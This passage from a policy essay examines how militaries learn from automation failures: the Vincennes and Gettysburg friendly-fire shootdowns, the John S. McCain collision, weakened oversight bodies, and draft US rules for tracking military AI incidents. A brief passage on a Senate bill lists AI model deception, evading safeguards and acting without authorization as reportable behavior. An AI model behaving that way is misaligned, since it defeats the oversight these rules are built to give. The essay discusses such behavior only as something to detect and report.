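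| Training | The ship left early and missed two regional exercises | The ship had trained little with its strike group | Yes, in part |
| Command climate | Officers did not check or challenge a false report | Sailors and staff did not stop a mistaken decision | Yes |
| Network | A busy internal voice circuit, but no data link fault that mattered | Link 16 outages and poor matching of IFF with shared tracks | Mostly new |

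The problem that most clearly recurred was in the command climate. The Navy calls speaking up firmly when you think a colleague or superior is making a mistake "forceful backup." U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of it on *Gettysburg* as one of three main causes, along with poor cohesion across the strike group and too little joint training. On *Vincennes*, one officer raised the possibility of an airliner but did not press it, and the air defense officer accepted a false report that he could have checked at a glance.

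The evidence on training is more mixed. *Vincennes* missed two exercises because the Navy sent it to the Gulf early, but it had practiced with ships and aircraft elsewhere. Fogarty judged its crew adequately trained, but found that an inexperienced officer had filled one of the main air defense posts after the captain moved a stronger officer to a new position beside him. The crew of *Gettysburg* needed to know how their particular carrier's jets would return, but had hardly worked with them.

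Public accounts of the *Gettysburg* case do not mention two equipment faults from 1988: a crew unable to see an aircraft's altitude, and an IFF panel picking up signals from the wrong part of the sky. Perhaps the Navy fixed both, or replaced the equipment for other reasons. But the investigation is heavily redacted, and altitude may not have mattered much in 2024.

If this pattern is real, it resembles the Army's experience with Patriot, where equipment was easier to correct than training. Each new crew has to learn to question a captain who is about to fire, and most of *Gettysburg*'s crew were probably small children or not yet born when *Vincennes* fired.

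But accident investigators will find poor communication or training in almost any accident, so finding them in two reports is weak evidence of a failure to remember. If nine in ten strike groups in the Red Sea had also trained less than they wanted to, the lack of training on *Gettysburg* would still be a real weakness, but it wouldn't explain why this ship fired on its own jets and the others didn't. A researcher would need to compare *Gettysburg* with ships that faced similar attacks and held fire.

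### Fixes made out of public view

More than 30 Navy surface ships had taken part in the Red Sea fighting by the time the investigation came out. An unnamed Navy officer told TWZ that the fighting had revealed faults in Aegis software that put crews at risk. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and had its contractors start on new software. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing Aegis deficiencies.

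This is some of the best evidence that a military can learn from failures it keeps secret. The Navy examined one ship's fault, looked for it elsewhere and paid for repairs before the public could read the investigation. Navy leaders have also said that ships in the Red Sea sent recordings of their engagements to analysts ashore and got advice back within days, where such reviews once took weeks or longer. In 1988, though, analysts produced their first results five days after the shootdown, even with the recordings traveling by courier.

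This part of the case fits well with the claim that secrecy does not harm learning, because engineers with clearances could read the data and correct the code while the exact IFF fault stayed secret.

But the Navy had been fighting in the Red Sea for more than a year before *Gettysburg* fired, and by its own account it learned only afterward how widespread the IFF fault was. The crew had seen frequent IFF trouble for weeks. Fast analysis ashore doesn't help much if a ship doesn't report that its equipment is failing. Analysts reviewing how a ship shot down a Houthi missile may also have no reason to look at how it labeled a friendly jet.

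The $55 million covers Aegis deficiencies in general, so the IFF repair may account for only part of it. The Navy officer said the service was "on a path" to clearing its backlog of faults, which suggests that the work was unfinished in December 2025. No public test shows how often the corrected software still fails to mark a friendly aircraft. The response to the IFF fault has therefore gone further than the response to most lessons in the auditors' reports, but outsiders can't yet confirm that the Navy has learned from it.

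#### What the aircrew knew

The aircrew who had been shot at shared their accounts with squadron mates, and those accounts appeared on social media in 2025, before the Navy had published anything detailed. Investigators who looked into why found that the aircrew "was upset that no action was being taken" to prevent another such incident and saw a lack of accountability, according to Air Force Times.

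The aircrew may have been wrong about this, since the Navy could have been rewriting software without telling them. If so, secrecy didn't stop the repair, but it kept people whose lives depended on the repair from knowing about it. A pilot who doesn't know whether a ship's IFF works can't decide sensibly how to approach the ship. The admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands, which should have given more crews the full account.

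Outsiders learned less. CENTCOM's first statement mentioned only the jet that *Gettysburg* had shot down, not the near miss. The public version of the investigation omits many of its conclusions and the disciplinary action that followed. It is also unclear why the captain left. TWZ says the Navy relieved him a little more than a month later, while The Washington Times says that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the report does not say whether the Navy fired him.

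#### Training the next crew

The Navy has also started 15 training initiatives, led by its center for surface and mine warfare. A senior official told Breaking Defense that the service had set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure lessons from mishaps become part of future training. The Navy has said little else about it in public.

An office like this could help preserve training lessons after the crews that learned them move on. It could revive Fogarty's proposal for missile exercises in which some of the targets are harmless, with the ship's own returning jets among them. It could also test whether a crew notices that its IFF has failed and tells the next shift.

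It will have less influence over some of the other causes. The same official said 18,000 of the Navy's positions at sea were unfilled. An office that writes lessons into courses can't fill those positions or give a cruiser more days with its carrier. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote when he signed the investigation that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. His remark points to decisions about when a group is ready to fight, which a training office can only advise on.

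### What two shootdowns can show about memory

Two accidents 36 years apart are very weak evidence of whether the Navy has become better or worse at recognizing aircraft. If such shootdowns happen at random, a count of two is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 over the same period, so the Navy could have been very unlucky or quite fortunate.

A larger problem is that nobody outside the Navy knows how many chances crews had to make the mistake. Suppose Aegis crews judged 10,000 doubtful aircraft through 1988 and a million afterward, with one mistaken shootdown in each period.

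| Doubtful aircraft after 1988 | Risk up to 1988 | Risk after 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | A hundredth of the earlier risk |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Twice the earlier risk |

These figures are invented, and the two shootdowns fit all three rows equally well. Real numbers are rarely available, but the inquiry into *Vincennes* reported some. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew with that experience would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the count leaves out aircraft that crews identified without a challenge, and one control center in the region handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week.

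The public has a rough count of Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, but not of the friendly aircraft that flew near American ships during them.

The count of mistakes is also incomplete. If both shots at the jets had missed, the public might not have heard about either. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired on an American MQ-9 drone by mistake and failed to bring it down, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Other such misses may not have become public.

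An institution can repeat an accident without having forgotten the earlier one. The Navy clearly remembers *Vincennes*, and its history office publishes a detailed account of the mistakes, but remembering the event does not keep every remedy in place. A captain may know the story well and still sail with a tired crew, a faulty IFF system and two days of joint training.

A better test would check, for each of Fogarty's recommendations, whether the Navy carried it out, whether ships still had the remedy in 2024 and whether it would have helped *Gettysburg*. A researcher could start with the proposal to include harmless targets in missile exercises, because exercise records should show how many such targets the crew faced and how many they fired at.

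The Navy could use recordings it already has to check whether it learned from the failure. Analysts could sample the friendly aircraft that flew near its ships in the Red Sea and count how often, and for how long, crews labeled them unknown or hostile before and after the IFF repair. A fall from 20 mislabeled aircraft per 1,000 to two, for example, would be strong evidence of learning, and the Navy could publish both rates without revealing what had made the equipment fail.

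## Whether learning depends on outside scrutiny

The Navy began repairing Aegis before the public could read about the *Gettysburg* shootdown, so a military can sometimes learn without outsiders checking. But many of the faults in the earlier cases lasted for years even though the people responsible could read all about them. If those people lacked money or resolve, and outsiders could have supplied both, secrecy may have prevented repairs without hiding anything from anyone in uniform. The argument runs as follows:

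1. Militaries leave some known faults unfixed because nobody with power gives them enough money or attention.
2. Pressure from legislators, reporters and families can supply both.
3. Secrecy keeps those people from hearing about the faults.
4. So secrecy leaves some faults unfixed, even when everyone able to fix them knows about them.

The first premise is well supported. In its own review of the Osprey, the Navy blamed funding priorities and insufficient urgency, and the Defense Science Board could not understand why there was never enough resolve to fix Patriot's weak friend-or-foe identification. The second is more doubtful, because outsiders may demand punishment instead of repairs, or lose interest after a year or two. The third does not account for outsiders who hold security clearances.

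A good test of the second premise would be a failure that both a military and an independent body investigated. The 2017 collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* comes close.

### How a working ship seemed to lose its steering

*McCain* had a new control system, the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, with touch screens for steering and speed. The Navy wanted it partly because as few as three sailors could run the bridge. In an investigation for ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed what happened before dawn on August 21, as the ship approached Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes:

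1. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, distrusted the system after months of mostly false alarms, so he had it put into backup mode. Normally, sailors at two stations must both agree before steering passes between them. In backup mode, one station can take it alone.
2. Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage steering and speed together, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed at the next station.
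3. During the handover, somebody accidentally moved the steering to that station too. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported that the steering had failed.
4. The handover also unlinked the throttles for the two propellers. When the second sailor slowed the ship, he slowed only the left propeller, and the ship swung left.

*McCain* crossed in front of an oil tanker, which hit it about three minutes after the helmsman's report. Ten sailors died. The steering had worked throughout, so in this automation failure the software did what its designers intended.

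### What the Navy and the safety board said

In its public summary that November, the U.S. Navy said the collision resulted primarily from "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance." It added that the crew did not know the control console well enough.

The U.S. Navy's longer *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), released ten weeks after the collision, criticized the equipment much more harshly. It found that the choice and layout of the controls did not follow the best industry practice. Most of the sailors interviewed considered the touch-screen throttle unusable and worked it with a trackball and buttons instead. The reviewers wrote that designers tended to add automation to save money, "without considering the effect to operators" trained on older equipment. The Navy's leading experts on designing equipment for human users, at Dahlgren,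 Virginia, had not taken part in specific reviews of the new bridge systems.

The reviewers contrasted this with Boeing, which kept conventional controls when it introduced electronic flight controls in the 777 airliner, and made sure they felt the same to pilots. They wrote that the Navy should not modernize such controls at all if it thought thorough testing was too expensive or slow.

But the review did not list the design among the collision's primary causes. It concluded that none of the four accidents it covered resulted from the material condition of the equipment. The design could still have been bad, since a confusing screen can be in working order.

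The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its findings in August 2019. Its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy. According to a list of findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision." One reason, according to a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, was that the sailor could not feel that the throttles were out of line. He might have noticed at once with two physical levers side by side.

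| | Navy, late 2017 | NTSB, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The crew's complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures | Poor Navy oversight, which led to inadequate training and procedures |
| Touch-screen controls | Badly designed, but not listed as a primary cause | Made the crew's errors more likely |
| Remedy for the design | Survey crews and review every version of the controls | Follow a published design standard when modernizing controls |
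| Steering modes | Send ships immediate advice on using all of them safely | Use computer-assisted modes except in an emergency |

The Navy's reviewers identified most of the design problem almost two years before the NTSB published its report. The NTSB tied the design directly to the deaths and put the main responsibility on the Navy rather than the crew.

### Who got the throttles changed

Four days after the NTSB's announcement, USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that destroyers would get mechanical throttles again. The Navy was already arranging the contract. The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* linked the change to the NTSB's report. But Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programs, credited fleet surveys that followed the Navy's own review. He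 said sailors' most common request was "just give us the throttles that we can use."

This is evidence that the Navy didn't need an outside report before it could learn, though it may not have acted without outside pressure. Two collisions that summer had killed 17 sailors, and the NTSB was investigating while the Navy surveyed its crews. The Navy Secretary had also announced a separate, independent panel, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review*. Because the Navy had published its recommendations, anyone could later ask whether it had carried them out.

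The Navy's record before the collision is better evidence of how it acted under less scrutiny. Eight of the first 12 ships with an integrated bridge system reported intermittently losing throttle control when changing speed quickly. The Navy traced the problem to the way control stations exchanged messages and fixed it across the surface fleet, though that took nine months. It could evidently fix a malfunction before any major accident had drawn attention to the system.

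The Navy did less about features that worked as designed but confused people. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that technicians sometimes disabled the touch screen so that an accidental tap would not move the rudder. By March 2017, *McCain*'s senior officers had designated the system a major problem. Yet a Navy official said that the Navy's database for tracking faults in major ship systems contained no report mentioning it until 2018. Senior officials may not have known enough about the problem to act on it, so this part of the case fits structural secrecy better than a lack of resolve.

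The outside investigation influenced what the Navy teaches. Naval Safety Command's lessons sheet for sailors, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, covers several of the issues in the NTSB's findings, including the decision to move thrust control in a crowded waterway and the lack of radio contact between the ships.

Publishing the Navy's review also helped it reach people inside the service. In 2018 an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, urged every surface warfare officer to read the review, which they could do without a clearance or password.

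#### How far the repair has gone

In December 2019 the Navy planned to fit the improved controls to 32 existing destroyers over seven years. Crews of two destroyers practiced with physical throttles ashore in November 2022 and gave daily feedback (Sullivan 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). In May 2023 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* was still waiting for its new bridge system, according to a later article by Sullivan.

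Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Machine Failing* that there was no evidence the redesign would draw on sailors' views. The training sessions are some evidence that it did. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) provides more. It reports that an engineer from Dahlgren's human-factors staff helped design new steering software for destroyers, and that the first crew to receive it commented on it during training. But the software was finished by then, and Ding had criticized this kind of late feedback.

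Physical throttles should make it easier to notice that the propellers are running at different speeds, but they would not by themselves stop somebody from accidentally taking over the steering. The sailors' preference is good evidence that the screens were hard to use. To show that the new controls are safer, though, the Navy would have to count mistakes. It could have crews transfer control of steering and speed 1,000 times in a simulator with each set of controls.

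### Checks by other parts of the Navy

Scrutiny from outside a ship can come from within the Navy. The Comprehensive Review reports that ships had recorded, on average, only 18 percent of the equipment defects that the Navy's inspection board found when it watched crews do the same maintenance. Finding the rest required a second group of trained people but no publicity.

Other internal checks were less useful. Members of visiting teams told the reviewers that they avoided "putting Sailors on report" before giving them a chance to improve. Specialists gave their frankest criticism to other specialists, and the captain had to search for it in long technical reports. Nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one expired training certification. Headquarters accepted plans that were supposed to reduce the resulting risk but mostly listed the missed training and a date for catching up. No independent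 organization checked whether the certification process followed its standards.

Public criticism had not solved this either. In 2015, two years before the collisions, GAO warned that the pace of operations left ships based overseas too little time for training and maintenance. Outside pressure can bring money and attention, but that warning didn't bring enough of either.

Improvements also faded. After an internal review around 2010 blamed cost-cutting for the fleet's declining readiness, the Navy put more sailors on its ships. Crew levels began to fall again in 2016, partly because the Navy had not budgeted enough for personnel.

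### What outsiders know about the lost F-16

Outsiders can't press for a repair until they know something went wrong. The hole in *McCain*'s side was impossible to hide. An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. The pilot survived, and the loss also became public quickly. Two days later, CENTCOM attributed it to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*.

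The military is still investigating the loss of the jet and has not released the cause. Slayton noted that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. Nobody has established that automation played a part, so the loss can't yet count as an automation failure. The Pentagon's new term, "incorrect targeting," is less specific than "friendly fire" because it could also describe a strike on the wrong building. Anyone counting attacks on friendly forces may therefore have to read the details of each case.

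### How publicity can backfire

Defenders of secrecy reply that public attention makes institutions defensive. The Navy's treatment of *McCain*'s crew gives this argument some support. The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. So did the chief petty officer who trained the crew on the system, though he had received at most an hour of instruction himself. The Navy demoted the helmsman and docked his pay. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing the system. At the end of 2019, a Navy spokesman still maintained that the system had not played a major role in the collision.

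A sailor who followed these cases might hesitate to admit that a control screen had confused him. But publicity was not the only reason for the punishments. The Navy has long held captains absolutely responsible for their ships, and it would probably have punished somebody for the collision even without press coverage.

Lawsuits can also make an institution more secretive. The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* were summaries for the public. The Navy kept its command investigations under legal privilege, along with the investigations it prepared for possible claims over the collisions.

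Suppose a navy's crews report 100 faults a year and it fixes 40 of them. Publicity then raises the share it fixes to 60 percent but frightens crews into reporting fewer faults.

| Faults reported | Share fixed | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100, without publicity | 40 percent | 40 |
| 100, with publicity | 60 percent | 60 |
| 70, with publicity | 60 percent | 42 |
| 60, with publicity | 60 percent | 36 |

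In this invented example, publicity does more harm than good if reports fall by more than a third. A navy can avoid much of that drop by publishing what went wrong while protecting the people who reported it, as NASA's reporting system does.

Critics of publicity also fear hasty repairs. The Navy did not rush the new throttles, since it planned to develop and test the hardware and software before the first installation. It issued instructions sooner, telling every destroyer captain within months of the collision to have one sailor steer and another control the speed whenever they used the system. Sanchez had ordered the same arrangement minutes before the crash. Dividing the controls is probably safer if a crew does it before entering crowded waters, but only if the sailors know how. Nearly a year passed before the Navy required captains to certify that their crews could do it.

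### Reviewers with clearances

A compromise is to let cleared people from outside the responsible organization read its secret records. They can ask why nobody has fixed a fault while keeping the fault secret from enemies. The NTSB had a similar role in the *McCain* case, since its public report omits passages that the Navy marked as controlled information.

The main American reviewers have very different powers.

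| Reviewer | What it may read | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Most Defense Department records, with separate approval for special access programs | Agencies, by suing for records, with exceptions for some intelligence material |
| Defense Department inspector general | The department's records | Contractors and others outside government, by subpoena |
| Operational test office | Any department records its director considers necessary | The services, which need its approval of their plans for operational tests of major weapons |
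| Advisory boards | Whatever the department shows their cleared members | Nobody |
| Congressional defense committees | Special access programs they oversee, except that only eight members may hear about waived ones | Witnesses and holders of documents, by subpoena |

The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, but must tell Congress. Congress can pass a law requiring a repair or withhold money, but neither the inspector general nor the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can order one. GAO's auditors could read about the Osprey's faults and publish recommendations, but had to wait for the Pentagon to act.

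These reviewers can still apply some outside pressure in private, which weakens the argument that secrecy removes it, but private pressure will usually be milder. A senator who reads a classified report about a faulty radar can question a general privately, but can't explain to voters why the radar needs more money. A reviewer may also miss a fault that nobody recorded, as complaints about *McCain*'s controls were missing from the Navy's own database.

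The Trump administration has weakened several of these checks. In January 2025 the president dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the members of the department's advisory boards removed. In May he cut the operational test office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying some of its work was redundant. In September he announced that the department would stop accepting anonymous complaints to inspectors general, although an anonymous letter had exposed the Osprey squadron's false records in 2001.

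GAO answers to Congress, so Hegseth can't cut its staff. After the fifteen-year term of its head, Gene Dodaro, ended in December 2025, the agency still published critical findings in 2026 on the Osprey and on the Pentagon's AI purchases. But GAO mostly audits programs and doesn't run weapon tests. With half as many people, the test office must examine fewer weapons or examine each less closely. If it misses a fault in a secret weapon, a reporter is unlikely to find it.

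## Rules for tracking AI incidents inside defense departments

The Pentagon's test office has half as many people as before, so the department relies more on those who build and use AI systems to report what goes wrong. In June 2026, no federal program comprehensively tracked AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee had just proposed one for the Pentagon in section 1501 of the annual defense bill.

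### The rules that already exist

Most rules on military AI concern what must happen before a system goes into use, and they do much less to make anyone record its failures afterward.

| Rule | Main purpose | Shared record of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Testing of autonomous weapons, with senior review of many of them before development and fielding | None; accidents go through ordinary military investigations |
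| White House framework on AI in national security (2024) | Bans on some uses of AI and risk checks on others | None; each agency was to have its own process for reporting misuse |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Faster adoption of AI | None |
| Model assessment framework required by the fiscal 2026 defense act | Common standards for judging AI models | None yet; the framework is not due until June 2027 |
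| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Named senior officers responsible for AI risks in each defense organization | No public register; accidents go to existing safety investigators |

Directive 3000.09 exempts some defenses against sudden missile attacks from senior review if a person supervises them. Patriot and Aegis largely fit this exemption when they protect bases and ships. Section 1513 of the House draft would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and add rules for AI that recommends targets or plans operations.

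It is unclear whether the 2024 White House framework still applies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and ordered a review of the resulting policies. Even if the framework still applies in full, its reporting process is for misuse, which does not necessarily include failures that occur when people use a model properly.

An investigation of an AI accident has the same limits on who can read it as any other military investigation, and the staff of another program that uses the same model have no general right to see it.

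### What would count as an incident

Section 1501 would require reports of "covered AI incidents," which the draft defines in four parts. The examples here are invented.

| What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|
| Causes unintended operational, safety or security harm | A drone's software picks out the wrong vehicle, and the drone destroys it |
| Operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits | A drone searches for targets beyond its assigned area |
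| Materially degrades performance or reliability, in real use or a realistic test | A model stops recognizing vehicles in heavy rain |
| Behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm | Software labels a friendly jet as a missile, and the crew cancels the shot |

The fourth part covers near misses. Tracking them would be a large change for air defense, where a canceled shot may go unrecorded outside the battery. The draft also covers "vulnerabilities," including systemic weaknesses that have not yet caused an incident.

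The draft is less clear about which machines the program would cover. It uses the definition of AI from a 2020 law, and that definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. Patriot's system for sorting radar tracks might qualify, although it relies on stored rules. The steering screens on *John S. McCain* probably would not.

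The definition also concerns what the AI system does, so it may miss accidents in which people misunderstand software that is working as designed. If a crew fires because it misreads a correct label, an official could reasonably decide that the AI didn't cause the accident, even though the crew's mistake might show that the display needs to change.

### From a report to a fix

Under section 1501, a report would go through these steps:

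1. Somebody promptly reports the incident to an official chosen by the defense secretary.
2. The official decides whether it needs a local, program-level or department-wide response.
3. For the two higher levels, the official coordinates whatever response the secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting the system or restricting its use.
4. A department-wide incident also requires a written plan to correct the problem. Somebody must confirm that any remedies in the plan are in place "before continued operational use."
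5. The official looks for trends across reports and issues alerts and guidance as appropriate.

The fourth step addresses one of the main weaknesses in the Patriot case, where the Army's evaluator believed it could not demand a plan from the training commands. An official acting for the defense secretary could demand one.

But confirming that a remedy is in place does not show that it works. A program could install a corrected model on every drone and pass the check, yet the drones could still confuse the same two vehicles. The incident would then not count as a lesson learned. Program-level incidents would not even need the written plan.

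The secretary would report to the defense committees every year from 2027 through 2031 on the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective actions taken. The reports would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Section 1501 does not require the Pentagon to publish them. Congress can require publication, and a later version of the same bill does so for the unclassified part of a study on Somalia.

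### Protection for people who report

Troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected channel. The department could not punish them or take action against their contracts "on the basis of that report alone." This protection follows the candor argument, but it is narrower than in the aviation programs.

For example, suppose an operator reports that she approved a wrong label without checking it. Her commander could not punish her for the report, but might punish her for the mistake after finding it in the system's logs. The draft directs the Pentagon to "emphasize non-punitive reporting" but does not specify whether that punishment would be allowed. It also lacks a promise like NASA's to keep her name confidential. The draft restricts only the department, so an engineer whose outside employer punishes him for a report would have to rely on other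 whistleblower laws.

The program would need a way to get timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. But someone has to record the data first, and the Patriot battalion with the broken recorders did not. Section 1501 does not specify what a system must record, although section 1513 would require the Pentagon to set standards for tracing and auditing what AI systems do.

### An ambulance in a secret test

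An example makes the draft's gaps easier to see. Suppose a contractor adapts a commercial image model to recognize targets for a secret drone developed under a special access program. In a test, the model labels an ambulance viewed from a steep angle as a missile launcher. An engineer notices the mistake, and nobody is hurt.

Two other programs have adapted the same commercial model. One uses it to sort satellite images, and the other to identify vehicles approaching military bases. Both systems are already in service, but the staff of these programs are not on the drone program's access list.

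#### Whether anyone has to report it

Section 1501 covers testing. If a drone's image model mislabels an ambulance in a test, the mistake could count as a near miss because the drone might attack an ambulance in combat. But engineers expect every image model to make some mistakes. If the model labels 10,000 vehicles in the test and gets 97 percent right, it makes 300 errors. The draft doesn't specify whether those count as 300 incidents, one or none.

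The engineer could instead report the trouble with steep angles as a vulnerability. This would be more useful than 300 separate reports, but only if somebody has noticed what the errors have in common.

#### Whether the official can read the report

The draft does not exempt special access programs, but it gives the designated official no automatic access to them. Under the Pentagon's 2024 rules, someone inside the drone program would normally have to nominate the official for access. The defense secretary could avoid this by choosing an official who already has access to all of these programs.

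Otherwise, the drone program could send a report that omits the drone and its mission. The report would still have to name the base model and its version so the official could connect it with the other two programs. The draft requires procedures to protect classified information sent through the voluntary channel, but includes no procedure for writing such a report.

#### Whether the other programs find out

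To choose the right level of response, the official needs to know who else uses the model, but section 1501 does not require programs to list their base models. If the report mentions only "target-recognition software," the official may well treat the problem as limited to the drone program.

Section 1512 of the draft would create a registry to track the versions, performance and security of AI systems. It would cover systems on platforms that serve many parts of the department, but not those on platforms built for a single program. The satellite tool might appear in the registry, but the drone probably would not.

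| Level the official chooses | What must happen | What the other two programs get |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Nothing further | An alert, if the official decides to send one |
| Program | Any response the secretary considers appropriate | Help only if the official knows they use the model |
| Department-wide | A written plan, and a check that its remedies are in place | The remedies, if the plan includes them |

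#### Whether the fault is in the base model

The contractor may have caused the error while adapting the model for the drone, in which case the other programs have nothing to fix. Those programs can check by testing their own versions of the model on ordinary photographs of ambulances taken from steep angles, without learning anything about the drone.

Anyone testing a model for a reported mistake would need enough photographs to find it. If the model makes the mistake in one of every 200 pictures taken from a particular angle, a test with 100 of them has only about a 39 percent chance of revealing it, while a test with 1,000 has a chance of over 99 percent. A useful alert would therefore include the error rate and the viewing angle, details that a cautious security officer might want to remove.

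#### Whether the other programs have to stop

If the official chooses a department-wide response, the rule about "continued operational use" applies. The drone is still in testing, so it has no operational use to suspend. The other two systems are in operational use, but the draft doesn't specify whether they must stop until their remedies are in place.

Stopping both the analysts' satellite tool and the guards' system may not be the safest choice. The analysts might manage without their tool for a week, but the guards might be worse at spotting a real threat without theirs. A sensible order might let the guards keep their system but require a person to check every vehicle it labels as hostile.

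### Shared models, frequent updates and outside vendors

Shared software complicates the ambulance case. Military programs have long shared faulty parts, as in the earlier example of five secret programs that each had to discover the same fault. A base model can spread a fault further because companies can adapt the model for weapons, intelligence and office work at the same time.

Sharing a base model also makes checking one system against another less reliable, though this is a common safeguard. Suppose two models each mislabel one vehicle in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will mislabel the same vehicle about once in 10,000, but if they inherited the same fault from a base model, both could be wrong as often as once in 100. A commander who compares the two systems might then become more confident in a wrong label, much as the Patriot batteries reinforced each other's mistake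 before the shootdown of Lieutenant White's jet.

A model update can bring back an error that engineers had fixed. The January 2026 strategy set the Pentagon a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, and section 1512 would put that goal into law. If a program got a new version every month, and each had a 5 percent chance of bringing back a particular error, the chance of that error returning at least once in a year would be 46 percent.

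The remedy is to keep the images that caused each failure and test every new version on them before anyone relies on it. Incident reports would have to include the model's version so that engineers know which repairs to check. The Pentagon would report each year on its progress toward the 30-day goal, but section 1501 sets no target for how quickly it must correct faults.

The people who trained the base model may be the best qualified to explain an error, but they may not have clearances. In that case they could not look at the drone's test images, and the drone program might not be able to tell them that it exists. They could work instead from unclassified pictures that produce the same error. Those pictures take time to make, and some errors may depend on a secret sensor that ordinary photographs can't imitate.

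### Reports with missing details

The Pentagon already requires its units to report cyber incidents. In 2022 GAO found that most of these reports were incomplete, and it partly blamed the department for not making any one organization responsible for proper reporting. Section 1501 would put one official in charge of AI incidents. That may help, but the official would also need the time and authority to send poor reports back.

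Missing details would be especially harmful when programs share a model. Suppose an analyst needs three facts to recognize a fault: the base model, its version and the conditions in which it failed. If units fill in each one 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 51 percent of reports will contain all three. To match reports from two programs, the analyst needs both to be complete, and the chance of that is 26 percent.

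Some units may report nothing, like many of the Army organizations that trained Ukrainian soldiers. Automatic reporting could reduce both missing and inaccurate reports, since software can record its own version and the time of an error more reliably than a tired operator can. But it can't detect every error. If a model labels an ambulance as a missile launcher with high confidence, nothing would trigger a report.

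### Gillibrand's bill on AI suppliers

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026), a separate Senate proposal, would require companies that provide "frontier" models to the Pentagon to report certain incidents. The defense secretary would decide which models count as frontier, based on their importance to national security.

| | House section 1501 | Gillibrand's bill |
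|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Left to the defense secretary | Suppliers of frontier models |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours or seven days for most incidents |
| When Congress hears | Once a year | Within seven days after the Pentagon receives a report or discovers an incident itself |
| Protection for people who report | Limited protection from the department | None |

The 72-hour deadline covers theft of a model, foreign attempts to obtain or influence one, compromised suppliers and tampering with training data. The seven-day deadline covers serious security weaknesses and "materially concerning" behavior that the company has not already disclosed. Such behavior includes deception, evading safeguards and acting without authorization.

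The bill would require the Pentagon, within 90 days of enactment, to give companies examples of what to report. Section 1501 has no such requirement, although its definition of an incident is at least as hard to apply as the bill's.

Gillibrand's bill might do little about the ambulance error. The secretary might not designate an image model as frontier, and mistaking one vehicle for another isn't clearly among the listed behaviors. The supplier might also never hear about an error in a secret test. The bill would be more useful if the supplier's own laboratory discovered a serious weakness in the model, because the Pentagon could then learn of it before it affected any of the three programs.

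The secretary would send each report to the contracting officer, the National Security Agency's AI security center, Cyber Command, several senior Pentagon offices and any other office the secretary thought appropriate. The bill doesn't require anyone to tell every program that uses the model, so a warning could reach headquarters within three days but never reach those programs.

The bill would also require a senior official to confirm, before the riskiest AI applications are used, that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, documented how it can fail and arranged to keep adequate logs. It would ban most autonomous weapons but allow supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships. The controls for these weapons would have to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and show the system's status clearly, a standard that *McCain*'s steering controls probably would not have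 met.

### Industry's objections

Wiley Rein advises contractors, and its analysis of section 1501 reflects their concerns. The firm called the definitions "incredibly broad" and noted that the draft does not define some of the harms.

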